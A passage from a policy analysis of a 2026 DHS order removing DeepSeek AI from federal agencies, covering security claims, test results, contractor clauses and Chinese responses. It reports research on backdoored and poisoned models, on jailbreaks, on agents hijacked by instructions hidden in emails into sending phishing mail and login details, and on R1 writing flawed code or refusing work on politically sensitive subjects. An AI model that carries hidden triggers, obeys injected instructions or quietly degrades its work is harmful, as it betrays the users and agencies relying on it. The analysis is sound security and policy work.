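The government has also run DeepSeek's models this way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using DeepSeek's programming interface. It did this to compare them with another Chinese company's model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and finished the work about two weeks before Mullin issued the order.

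On this view, DHS should have banned only the hosted service and the app, which is close to what the Senate bill that Congress Docket summarizes would do. To justify removing downloaded models too, DHS has to rely on its fifth claim. DHS wrote only that the models "may" have such flaws, and none of the footnoted sources that Bot Mutiny names is mainly a security test of a model.

### Malicious files and harmful training

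DHS's fifth claim combines two dangers. The first is ordinary malware, meaning instructions that a computer carries out. Some older formats for AI models can hold program code as well as numbers, and the code runs as soon as someone opens the file. Criminals have uploaded such files to public websites under harmless names.

DeepSeek publishes its main models in a newer format, safetensors, which stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Opening such a file does not run any code from it. Some of DeepSeek's releases have also included short programs for loading the model, but these are readable text, and an engineer can inspect them or use independent software instead. Downloading from the wrong place is a greater risk. In early 2025 the security company Positive Technologies found that two packages on a public site for Python software, neither made by DeepSeek,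 imitated its name and stole data from developers' computers.

An agency can use familiar methods to guard against malware in the model files. Its staff can scan the files, compare their hashes with the ones DeepSeek published, and run the model on a server with no outside connection, so that any malware they missed could not send data out.

The second danger is harmful behavior that the model learned in training. The model's weights only determine what text it produces, but that text can cause harm if a programmer installs insecure code the model wrote or other software carries out a command it produced. Virus scanners cannot detect this danger because the weights contain no malicious code, such as instructions for deleting files or contacting a server.

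A developer could also train a model to behave well until it sees a particular word or situation, called a trigger. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior remained after the usual safety training.

Outsiders may also be able to plant a trigger. Lohn cited a 2025 study by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 documents in a model's training data were enough. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than R1. Neither experiment involved DeepSeek's models, so the results show that a hidden trigger is possible but not that DeepSeek's models have one.

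### Government tests of DeepSeek's models

CAISI ran the most extensive public tests. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the model weights locally rather than using the developers' own services. CAISI's results therefore apply directly to downloaded models, unlike NowSecure's.

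One of the two kinds of attack CAISI tested was the jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get around the model's training to refuse it. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

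The other attack is agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email or run programs. CAISI defines hijacking as putting malicious instructions into data the agent may read, to make it do something harmful. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent out users' login details.

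Hijacking matters much more to a federal agency than jailbreaking. The Treasury lawyer is not trying to get malware out of the model, so it makes little difference that someone else could. Jailbreaks mainly help outside attackers, such as those who broke into South Korean banks in the fall of 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, they reportedly used a tool that relied on a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from the Treasury would not affect such attackers, because they can download the weights themselves.

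Suppose the Treasury built an agent that read incoming email and drafted replies. An attacker anywhere could send the department a message with hidden instructions to forward other emails. A DeepSeek agent would be more likely to obey, even if it ran on an American server. The attacker would need no help from DeepSeek or the Chinese government.

If the model only summarizes documents and has no tools, a hijacker can at worst distort the summary. The summary might also be slanted without an attack. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, which would be a problem if a lawyer's memo concerned forced labor in Xinjiang.

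The 2025 evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. The Trump administration had told CAISI to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as showing that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to check how CAISI made its comparisons, but the choice of American models alone cannot explain a gap as large as 94 to 8 percent. CAISI also compared DeepSeek with an American model that has public weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and not only with closed systems.

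### CrowdStrike's test of insecure code

The result closest to a hidden trigger comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company. In November 2025 its researchers reported that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain subjects politically sensitive in China. They ran the published weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused the effect.

The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in the background details, such as who the software was for. They gave R1 each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and did the same with several other models. When the prompts had no sensitive details, 19 percent of R1's answers contained a security vulnerability. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to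 write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, although it often planned a full answer first.

CrowdStrike thought the flaws were more likely a side effect of training than something DeepSeek had planted. Chinese rules require AI models to follow the government's political line, and a model that learns to treat Tibet or Falun Gong as bad subjects might also learn to do worse work when they come up.

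A side effect could still cause harm. If a State Department office paid for software to protect Tibetan exiles from surveillance, code written by R1 might make that software easier for China to break into. Few federal projects mention such subjects, though, and the 19 percent figure means programmers should check R1's code whatever it is for. The test also shows that outsiders can find this kind of behavior in published weights, but only if they think to test the subjects that trigger it.

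### Tests of V4

R1, the model in these tests, was a year and a half old when Mullin issued the order. There is less public evidence about the security of V4, the model family that was current in July 2026.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1. It measured ability in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found the model about eight months behind the best American models. The published evaluation also covers cost, but includes no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or hidden triggers.

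The cost results show what agencies give up under the order. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost. But by April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

CAISI included V4 in the hijacking tests for its July assessment of GLM-5.2. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, though its automated search for new attacks worked better on GLM-5.2 than on closed American models. V4 therefore probably remains easier to hijack than the best American models, but GLM-5.2's result shows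 that not every Chinese model has this weakness.

The July comparison was slightly uneven because CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run for the public, while downloaded weights come without such filters. This is a fair test of what an agency would get by default, but an agency could add its own filters.

*Security Stress Test*, a study by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) for the research organization FAR.AI, found that jailbreaks got past V4 Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, on subjects that included cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without changes, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed a known weakness. But these results, like the 2025 jailbreak figures, are little help in judging the danger to an agency whose own staff are the users.

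Together, the tests support only part of DHS's fifth claim. CAISI, CrowdStrike and FAR.AI did not report finding malware in DeepSeek's weights or proof of a deliberately planted trigger, but they did find that its models are easier to misuse and hijack. That is a good reason to keep the models out of agents that handle email or run programs, but a much weaker reason to remove one that summarizes documents on a closed server.

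### Replies to the objection

Supporters of the order can answer that a clean test result does not prove a model is safe. Testers cannot try every possible prompt, and a name, a date or an unusual phrase could trigger unsafe behavior. In a heading of its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models' behavior can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

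But this reply applies to every language model. American developers could also plant triggers, and testing couldn't rule those out either. Lohn noted that Chinese authorities have the same worry about foreign AI. To single out DeepSeek, DHS needs a reason to think the company is more likely than other developers to plant triggers.

A government that can demand a company's data under Chinese law may also be able to demand that the company alter a model. The objection that the law matters only for data on DeepSeek's servers does not account for this. Tests cannot show whether DeepSeek would comply, but the D.C. Circuit's decision on Anthropic suggests that a reasonable fear of such changes might be enough to defend the order in court.

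Still, published weights would be poorly suited to espionage. DeepSeek would have to choose the trigger before release, without knowing which agencies would download the model. Researchers anywhere could then look for it, and finding it would damage the company's business worldwide. DeepSeek also could not change the copy on the Treasury's server, whereas it can change its hosted service at any time. A hidden trigger in the weights is therefore possible but less likely than data collection through the app, and a closed server would limit the damage.

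Another reply is that a single ban is easier to follow than a set of conditions. If the order allowed DeepSeek on closed servers, each agency would have to check where a tool sent its prompts, who ran the model and whether it could use other software. Many small boards and commissions have nobody who could do this. An employee can also remember "no DeepSeek" more easily than a rule that allows the model but forbids the app of the same name.

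This reply works well for small agencies and ordinary staff but less well for enforcement, because the order's broader scope includes the copies that are hardest to find. The House Homeland Security Committee pointed out that companies can adapt and rename a model and put it in other products without disclosing its origin, and that such copies are far harder to trace than equipment.

DHS could have kept most of the benefit of a simple rule by banning DeepSeek by default and letting approved technical teams run the weights on closed servers. The exception procedure allowed something similar, but only for agencies that applied within 60 days. On the public evidence, there is a strong case for removing the app and hosted service and a good case for banning DeepSeek agents. The case for banning isolated copies depends mainly on how much weight one gives to a danger that nobody has found.

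### American companies also collect data

American AI services also ask for an account and record what users type and which device they use. Many keep conversations for weeks or longer. Security researchers have found flaws in their apps too. Critics can therefore ask why DHS treats these practices as a threat only when the company is Chinese.

American suppliers and DeepSeek differ in who can get a federal agency's data. An American supplier's contract can limit where it stores prompts and whether it trains on them, and the agency can enforce those limits in American courts. American law also lets the government demand data from companies, but a Treasury memo obtained this way would go back to the government that wrote it. DeepSeek offers agencies no comparable protection against demands from the Chinese government.

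The objection is stronger for people outside the US government. A French ministry worried about foreign access has reason to be careful with both American and Chinese services. It might well prefer a downloaded model, whatever its origin, for the same reason as the American companies in Lohn's testimony. So the comparison with American services adds to the argument that where a model runs can matter more than who made it, but it does not weaken the case against DeepSeek's app.

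### Other Chinese models

The order names no other Chinese AI developer, even though the first three claims would apply to any company that runs its service in China. The order would allow a civilian agency to replace DeepSeek with a Qwen model from Alibaba or a Kimi model from Moonshot AI, though other rules might prevent this. If the agency used either company's own hosted service, its prompts would again go to a company under Chinese law.

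A broader bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar agencies from using AI developed in China, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. According to Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, the Federal Acquisition Security Council would have 60 days to list AI from foreign adversaries, and the Office of Management and Budget would publish the list within 180 days. The Council would then update it at least every 180 days. An owner could have its product removed from the list by certifying that it did not come from a foreign adversary.

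DHS can reply that the 2018 Act works one supplier at a time. DeepSeek was a reasonable place to start because it was the best-known Chinese developer and had the most public evidence against it. American courts generally let agencies address a problem in steps. But if DHS's worry is Chinese law, an order against a single company removes only a small part of the risk, and an agency that switched to another Chinese service would gain very little.

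### The September advisory on distillation

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of "malicious distillation". The agencies objected to large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, not to DeepSeek's open use of distillation with its own R1. According to the advisory, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China has dismissed such claims, according to Chan.

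Some news coverage connected this dispute to the order. The description of Gonzalez's article on the ban noted that American firms have long accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. But Mullin could not have cited the advisory in the DHS order, because the three agencies published it 46 days after the order's date. DHS could have mentioned it in the October notice, but Bot Mutiny reports no reference to it there.

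The footnotes contain an indirect link to the accusation that DeepSeek copied American models. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, by the Select Committee on the CCP, makes that accusation alongside its claims about user data. The risks that Bot Mutiny and Woollacott quote from the order concern only data and security.

Distillation is a separate complaint because it harms different people. If DeepSeek copied abilities from an American model, it harmed the American company that paid to develop them. A Treasury lawyer who uses the copy is no more likely to lose a memo to China than if DeepSeek had trained the model entirely by itself. Copying a competitor's model also falls outside the 2018 Act's definition of supply chain risk.

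Distillation also calls for a different remedy, because removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies does not stop the company from sending questions to American models through other accounts. American developers have to detect those accounts themselves. An analyst cited in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* thought that sharing information among the laboratories could help. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether distillation of this kind broke American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage.

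Distillation could affect an agency's security because a model trained on an American model's answers can learn that model's skills without learning all of its safeguards. This might help explain why DeepSeek's models are capable but easy to jailbreak. An agency would still have to test the model to know how safe it is, and the result would matter more than where the training examples came from.

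## What government contractors must do

Mullin addressed the order to agencies, so it binds companies only through their contracts. Federal contracts include standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, and one of these clauses requires contractors to follow orders under the 2018 Act. A software firm that sells to the Treasury therefore has to keep DeepSeek out of that work only if its contract contains the clause.

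### Two versions of the clause

The clause is FAR 52.204-30, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023). The rule that introduced it, published on GovInfo, applied to solicitations (the documents in which agencies invite offers) issued on or after December 4, 2023. Contracting officers also had six months to add the clause to existing indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency places orders as needs arise. Other contracts from before December 4, 2023 may lack the clause, but according to LexBlog it also had to go into later orders and modifications, so some may have gained it since.

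A newer clause, 52.240-91, is now replacing this one. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the FAR simplified, and the rewrite gathered the security bans into Part 40. The new clause combines the rules on orders under the 2018 Act with separate bans on Kaspersky software, TikTok and certain Chinese telecommunications equipment.

Agencies have adopted the new text one at a time, through memos called class deviations that let them depart from the published FAR. The Treasury has used it in new contracts since November 3, 2025, under *Class Deviation No. 2025-00021* (Monico, 2025). The Office of Personnel Management adopted it only in May 2026, through *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 40* (Manning, 2026). Under both memos, contracting officers decide whether to amend existing contracts. A firm with several federal customers may therefore have the old clause in one contract and the new one in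 another.

The old and new clauses differ mainly in the deadline for reporting a banned product. Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* gives it as three business days under the old clause and 72 hours under the new one. A firm that discovers DeepSeek in its work at noon on a Friday would have until Wednesday under the old clause, but only until noon on Monday under the new one.

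### What counts as providing or using DeepSeek

Under clause 52.204-30, a contractor may not "provide or use as part of the performance of the contract" anything that an applicable order prohibits. DHS orders apply to civilian agencies' contracts. For contracts from a Defense Department office, the Secretary of Defense's orders apply instead. The December 2025 law separately bars Pentagon contractors from using DeepSeek in their work on those contracts.

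The clause bans products and services that are either "produced or provided by" the named company. The ban therefore still covers a DeepSeek model that an American cloud company runs in its own data center, because DeepSeek produced the model. The clause is clearer on this point than the order, which refers to "DeepSeek implementations".

The clause does not define "use", so it is harder to tell when a firm uses a product to perform a contract than when it provides one to an agency. After the Acronis order, the National Law Review reported that officials were still drafting a final version of the 2023 rule, which could define the term.

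The words "as part of the performance of the contract" suggest that the ban covers only use connected with the federal work. The 2018 statute against Huawei and ZTE generally stops agencies from hiring a company that relies on the banned equipment anywhere in its business, but clause 52.204-30 has no such rule. A contractor's marketing staff can use DeepSeek to write advertisements for private customers, but its support staff may not paste a Treasury employee's question into the same app.

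Some uses support a contract only indirectly. A payroll system, for example, pays the people who work on the Treasury contract along with everyone else at the firm. It is probably outside the ban, but there is no official guidance.

A coding assistant is a clearer case. If the firm's programmers use DeepSeek to write software for the Treasury, they are using it to perform the contract, which the clause forbids. The order probably does not cover the finished program, so the Treasury could keep it even though the contractor broke the clause.

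### Checks before and during a contract

A company's duties start before it wins a contract. Under a companion provision, 52.204-29 (52.240-90 in the rewrite), a company that makes an offer states that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and does not plan to provide or use banned products. It must disclose any that it does plan to provide or use.

During the contract, the firm must check SAM.gov at least once every three months, or as the contracting officer advises. It can search the site for "FASCSA order" or, according to Mondaq, download a list. If a new order might affect its supplies, the firm must make another reasonable inquiry and report any banned product it has provided to the government or used in the work.

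Clause 52.204-30 defines a reasonable inquiry as one designed to uncover information "in the entity's possession", and it does not require an audit. A contractor should easily find a product like Acronis backup software this way, since the name will normally be on an invoice or a license. DeepSeek is harder to find because a firm's records may show only a tool's brand name and not the model it uses.

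A contractor could search its records properly, find nothing and satisfy the inquiry requirement while one of its tools still used DeepSeek. It could still be in breach, because the ban has no exception for firms that did not know. It is safer to ask suppliers in writing which models they use. After the Acronis order, Morgan Lewis similarly recommended that affected contractors immediately check whether they or their subcontractors used or resold the banned products.

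Contractors must also put the substance of the clause into their subcontracts and "other contractual instruments", including those for ordinary commercial products. GSA has told its contractors that this requirement applies at every level of the supply chain. Subcontractors do not have to check SAM.gov every three months, but they must inquire and report.

Sellers of cheap online tools are likely to fall outside this chain. A firm that buys a monthly software subscription usually accepts the seller's standard terms with a click, and those terms are unlikely to include a federal purchasing clause. The seller may not know that any of its customers works for the government.

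### The SAM.gov listing and the months before publication

Published accounts of the DeepSeek order do not mention a SAM.gov listing, so it is unclear whether one exists or when it appeared. Contractors can search the site to check whether the order is listed.

The listing matters because the FAR gives contractors two ways to learn of an order, SAM.gov and the solicitation itself. An order missing from SAM.gov applies to a purchase only if the agency names it in the solicitation. The FAR does not mention the Federal Register. Wiley, writing about DHS's order against Acronis, took the simpler view that DHS orders apply to solicitations and contracts issued after the order "is made public". On that view, the October notice was enough.

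The result for a particular contract depends on when the agency issued the solicitation.

| Date of solicitation | Whether the ban on DeepSeek applies |
|---|---|
| Before July 24, 2026 | Only if the contracting officer adds the order by amending the solicitation or modifying the contract |
| July 24 to October 19, 2026 | Probably not, unless SAM.gov already listed the order or the agency names it in the solicitation or a later modification |
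| From October 20, 2026 | Yes on Wiley's view; under the FAR's wording, if SAM.gov lists the order or the agency names it |

The middle row is the hardest case. Clause 52.204-30 makes an exception for orders issued after the solicitation, but Mullin issued his on July 24. Read literally, the clause would bind a firm answering an August solicitation to an order the government had kept from it. The FAR's rule on unlisted orders and Wiley's reading both avoid this result.

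A firm with an older contract that checked SAM.gov in August and found no DeepSeek order had also done what the clause required. The time limit for a report runs from when the firm identifies a banned product or a subcontractor tells it about one, not from the July date.

A firm that checks SAM.gov every three months could learn of the order well after it is published. If it last checked on October 15, it might not check again until mid-January. The clause does not require it to read the Federal Register, but a firm that has seen news of the order would be unwise to wait for its next check.

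DHS has since done the same with its Acronis order, which is dated July 31 but was published on October 30, after the period for requesting exceptions had ended. Unlike the DeepSeek order, which requires removal at once, the Acronis order gives agencies 180 days to remove the products, according to Wiley. Companies whose work relied on Acronis therefore still had almost three months after publication to help their customers replace it.

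### A help-desk tool at the Treasury

Suppose a software firm won a contract in the spring of 2026 to maintain a case-tracking system for the Treasury. Its support staff use another company's help-desk tool to draft answers to users' questions. At noon on Friday, November 13, the tool's maker mentions that the tool writes the drafts with a DeepSeek model hosted on an American cloud company's servers in Virginia.

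To find out whether its contract is covered, the firm should first look for the clause. A Treasury contract from spring 2026 should contain the new version, 52.240-91, under which DHS orders apply.

The Treasury issued the solicitation before July 24, however, so the ban applies only if the contracting officer has added the order to the contract. If not, the firm has not broken the ban by using the tool. It must still report the tool, because the clauses require contractors to inquire and report about new orders even when the ban does not apply.

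The firm uses the tool in performing the contract, because its staff use it to answer Treasury employees. The order applies even though the model runs in Virginia, because DeepSeek produced it. The location does affect the risk, however. If the cloud company kept the prompts in the United States, the firm should tell the Treasury, to help the department judge whether any data had reached China.

The firm must tell the Treasury's contracting officer within 72 hours, by noon on Monday, November 16. Under the old clause it would have until Wednesday, November 18.

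Under clause 52.204-30, this firm's first report would have to include the contract number, the tool's name and description, the company that supplied it, DeepSeek's name as the banned source, and anything the firm readily knew about reducing the risk. The firm would then have ten business days to send a second report on how it had tried to keep banned products out and what more it would do. If it sent the first report on November 18, the second would be due on December 3, allowing for Thanksgiving.

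A firm that worked for the Treasury only as a subcontractor should also notify the company that hired it. That company's own reporting period would start when it received the notice.

The firm may be able to keep using the tool for the Treasury for a few days if the contracting officer has not yet added the order to the contract. But the Treasury must itself remove DeepSeek from its systems, so it is likely to ask the firm to stop.

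The old clause lets a contractor ask for a waiver when an agency adds a new order to the contract. The firm must identify the product and explain why it needs the waiver. The contracting officer can decline to pursue the request, and only the official who issued the order can grant a waiver. The clause sets no deadline, but Mullin's order gave agencies only until September 22 to ask for exceptions, so a waiver request in November might come too late. The firm would probably do better to ask the tool's maker for a different model.

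A contractor can keep using DeepSeek for all its private customers, since the order does not restrict private business, as The Korea Times reported. But it must keep its federal and private work separate. If DeepSeek sorts every customer's questions from a single queue, it will read the Treasury's too. A second account for Treasury questions, with DeepSeek switched off, would solve this. A small firm might find it easier to drop DeepSeek altogether, even for private customers.

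### Penalties

Clause 52.204-30 sets no penalty, so an agency would rely on its general powers over contractors. It could reject the product, require a replacement or end the contract for default. In a serious case it could also debar the company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

A company that hides the problem could also face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a general law against cheating the government. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement to support one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim.

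The help-desk firm would therefore face little risk under this law if it reported the tool in November and replaced it. The risk would be greater if the Treasury had added the order to the contract and the firm kept sending bills without disclosing that it still used DeepSeek. Even then, the government would have to show that the firm's silence was material, meaning that it could have affected the Treasury's decision to pay. A company that denied using banned products in an August offer, when it could not have seen the order, would have a good defense because it did not know that its statement was false.

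## Responses from Beijing and Washington

China's government objected to the order on October 20, the day after the notice went online. In Washington, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it and called for a wider ban. Both sides treated the order as new, although it had been in force for almost three months.

### Beijing's objections

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded first, at a regular briefing. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026), she said that China opposes overstretching the idea of national security and politicizing science, technology and trade. "We will resolutely safeguard the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies," she added, without threatening any particular step.

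The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller response that evening, reported in English by the state newspaper Global Times in *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). A ministry spokesperson called the order discriminatory and said Washington was using national security as a cover for holding back Chinese companies. The spokesperson also asked the US to revoke the order, saying it disregarded understandings between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president.

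On security, the ministry argued that China has laws to protect networks and privacy, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. It added that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate.

DHS and the ministry disagree most directly about Chinese law. The ministry cites the Cybersecurity Law as a protection for users, but the same law requires network companies to help the police and state security agencies. Chinese law restricts what companies and hackers may do with people's data, but it offers much less protection against the Chinese state, which is the danger DHS described.

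Obeying local law abroad does not remove that danger either, because a company can be subject to two countries' laws at once. If DeepSeek promised to keep the Treasury's prompts private and Chinese state security then demanded them, the company would have to break its promise or defy its own government.

The charge of discrimination is stronger. DHS named one Chinese company for risks that others would also pose, and it based its case partly on Chinese law. But the 2018 Act does not single out China, and the first public order under it was against Acronis, a Swiss company.

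A Global Times story on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), *美接连出台措施限制中国人工智能企业，中方：将采取必要措施予以回应*, also criticized the notice for not specifying the alleged security risks or setting a deadline for removal. The criticism about risks is wrong, since the order in the notice's appendix has a section on them, but the notice does lack a deadline.

DeepSeek has said much less publicly than the Chinese government. The Chinese reports of October 20 and 21 quote officials and analysts but no one from the company.

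### Threats of countermeasures

The Commerce Ministry ended its reply by warning that China would take "all necessary measures", but only against an action that "substantively harms China's interests". This condition makes it easy for Beijing to do nothing. Civilian agencies' known use of DeepSeek was light, so the order probably cost the company very little money.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) omits the condition, which makes the warning look firmer than it was. It also combines the reply with a second one from the same day. On October 19, the State Department had imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets, under a different law. In that second reply, the ministry said Chinese AI companies owed their progress to research and investment, and it threatened to respond unless Washington reversed course.

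Beijing used its strongest language a month later, in response to a US rule on computer chips. The US Commerce Department issued the rule on November 16 to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. The rule also required licenses for shipping such chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Chinese Commerce Ministry replied, "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures" (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary steps" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

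The table separates these warnings by the American measure each one answered.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | US measure | Warning | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 | Commerce Ministry | Restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission and DHS | Further countermeasures if the US added new restrictions | Several countermeasures the same day |
| October 20 | Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry | DeepSeek order | To protect Chinese companies' rights; no specific step | None reported |
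| October 20 | Commerce Ministry | DeepSeek order | All necessary measures against substantive harm | None reported |
| October 20 | Commerce Ministry | Sanctions on five companies | Necessary measures unless the US reversed course | None reported |
| November 17 | Commerce Ministry and Guo Jiakun | Chip rule | Countermeasures if the US persisted | None reported |

The August case shows what China can do when it decides to act. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) lists the steps:

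- stricter reviews of exports to the US of drones, drone parts and related technology;
- measures against seven American entities, six of them for helping the US enforce sanctions related to Xinjiang;
- an end to follow-up factory inspections by US-based certification bodies under China's product safety system;
- a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that contain foreign software.

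The printer investigation most closely resembles the DeepSeek order because the ministry has the same kind of concern about foreign software in Chinese offices as DHS has about DeepSeek. The investigation covers driver and embedded software that foreigners "developed, tested or maintained", and the ministry is examining whether equipment with such software affects national security.

China announced these steps twelve days after the date on the DeepSeek order, but probably not because of it. The order was not yet public, and Xinhua's account does not mention DeepSeek. The DHS measures in question seem to have been about forced labor in Xinjiang.

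The ministry warned that "new restrictive measures" would bring further countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). The DeepSeek order was already in force by then, so Beijing could treat it as either an old measure or a new one.

Chinese law gives Beijing several ways to respond to the DeepSeek order. Article 26 of the Data Security Law allows China to take reciprocal measures when another country discriminates against it in trade or investment involving data technology. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze assets, refuse visas and ban dealings with people or organizations on a countermeasure list. China can also use cybersecurity reviews. After one in May 2023, regulators told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. A similar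 decision against an American AI company would be the nearest equivalent to Mullin's order, but it would have little effect because the best-known American AI services do not officially operate in mainland China.

*China's Commerce Ministry formally opposes the US order on DeepSeek* (2026), a 24/7 Wall St. article for investors, described the ministry's wording as the kind China uses before a concrete response. No such response had become public by early December.

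Both governments had reasons to avoid a fight over DeepSeek. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year, with a trade truce due to expire on January 10, 2027. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI chips and export controls remained the large unresolved disputes. The DeepSeek ban was minor by comparison, since few civilian agencies used the product.

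Trump and Xi had also agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In its reply on DeepSeek, the Commerce Ministry combined its warning with a request that the US make good use of the AI dialogue.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, three days before the notice went online, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI and the rest to solar power and biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 of them and restrict exports of the other 26, which generally means that an exporter needs a license.

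The prohibited items include the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, central government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The list would restrict certain methods for designing AI chips. It also covers AI that writes and alters malicious code or helps find security flaws.

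The draft would not restrict most of DeepSeek's foreign business. It exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. An American agency could therefore still have obtained DeepSeek's hosted service and published weights if DHS had allowed it.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could need permission to install a model on a foreign customer's own computers if doing so transferred restricted technology out of China. The company could get easier treatment if it used its own cloud abroad. Exports of open-source AI technology could qualify for automatic licenses, which suggests that DeepSeek might need a license before it published a new model containing restricted technology, but could probably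 get one easily.

No published account says that China drafted these controls because of the DeepSeek order. The 24/7 Wall St. item comes closest, mentioning the controls alongside China's objection without claiming that one caused the other. The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country.

Chinese officials could have learned of the order before October if DeepSeek received the notices that the 2018 Act requires and passed them on. There is no evidence that this happened. A list that includes solar cells and gene therapy would also be an odd reply to a ban on one AI company, and ministries would normally need months to prepare such a list.

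A better explanation is that Beijing also worries about who can use its best AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The public could comment on the draft until November 15, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since October 16.

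### Moolenaar and the pending bills

Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, called DeepSeek "a dangerous AI model that has no place in the federal government" and the order a "commonsense AI guardrail". In the statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, he said the Chinese Communist Party uses DeepSeek to spy, to steal and to get around export controls on chips. DHS's case for the order concerned only spying and the security of the models.

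He also said that his own bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would build on the order if passed by banning all models from foreign adversaries. The Senate's DeepSeek bill, S. 765, takes a different approach.

The Senate bill S. 765 would add little to the order at civilian agencies because it covers only the DeepSeek app and its successors. It would require exceptions for national security and research, and agencies could use them without meeting a deadline like the order's 60-day one.

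The main advantage of S. 765 over the order is that it would last longer, because a Secretary of Homeland Security can rescind the order, but only Congress could repeal a statute. The bill would also apply to executive agencies generally, both civilian and military.

Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act is broader and would shift the burden of proof. The Council now has to make a case against each supplier. Under the bill, it would list AI by country of origin, and an owner who objected would have to certify a different origin. The Council could list Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, without showing that they had any particular security flaw.

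The bill has an exception for research, so NIST could keep testing Chinese models without relying on a deadline that has already passed. No exception would obviously cover a civilian office that wanted a cheap model for summarizing documents.

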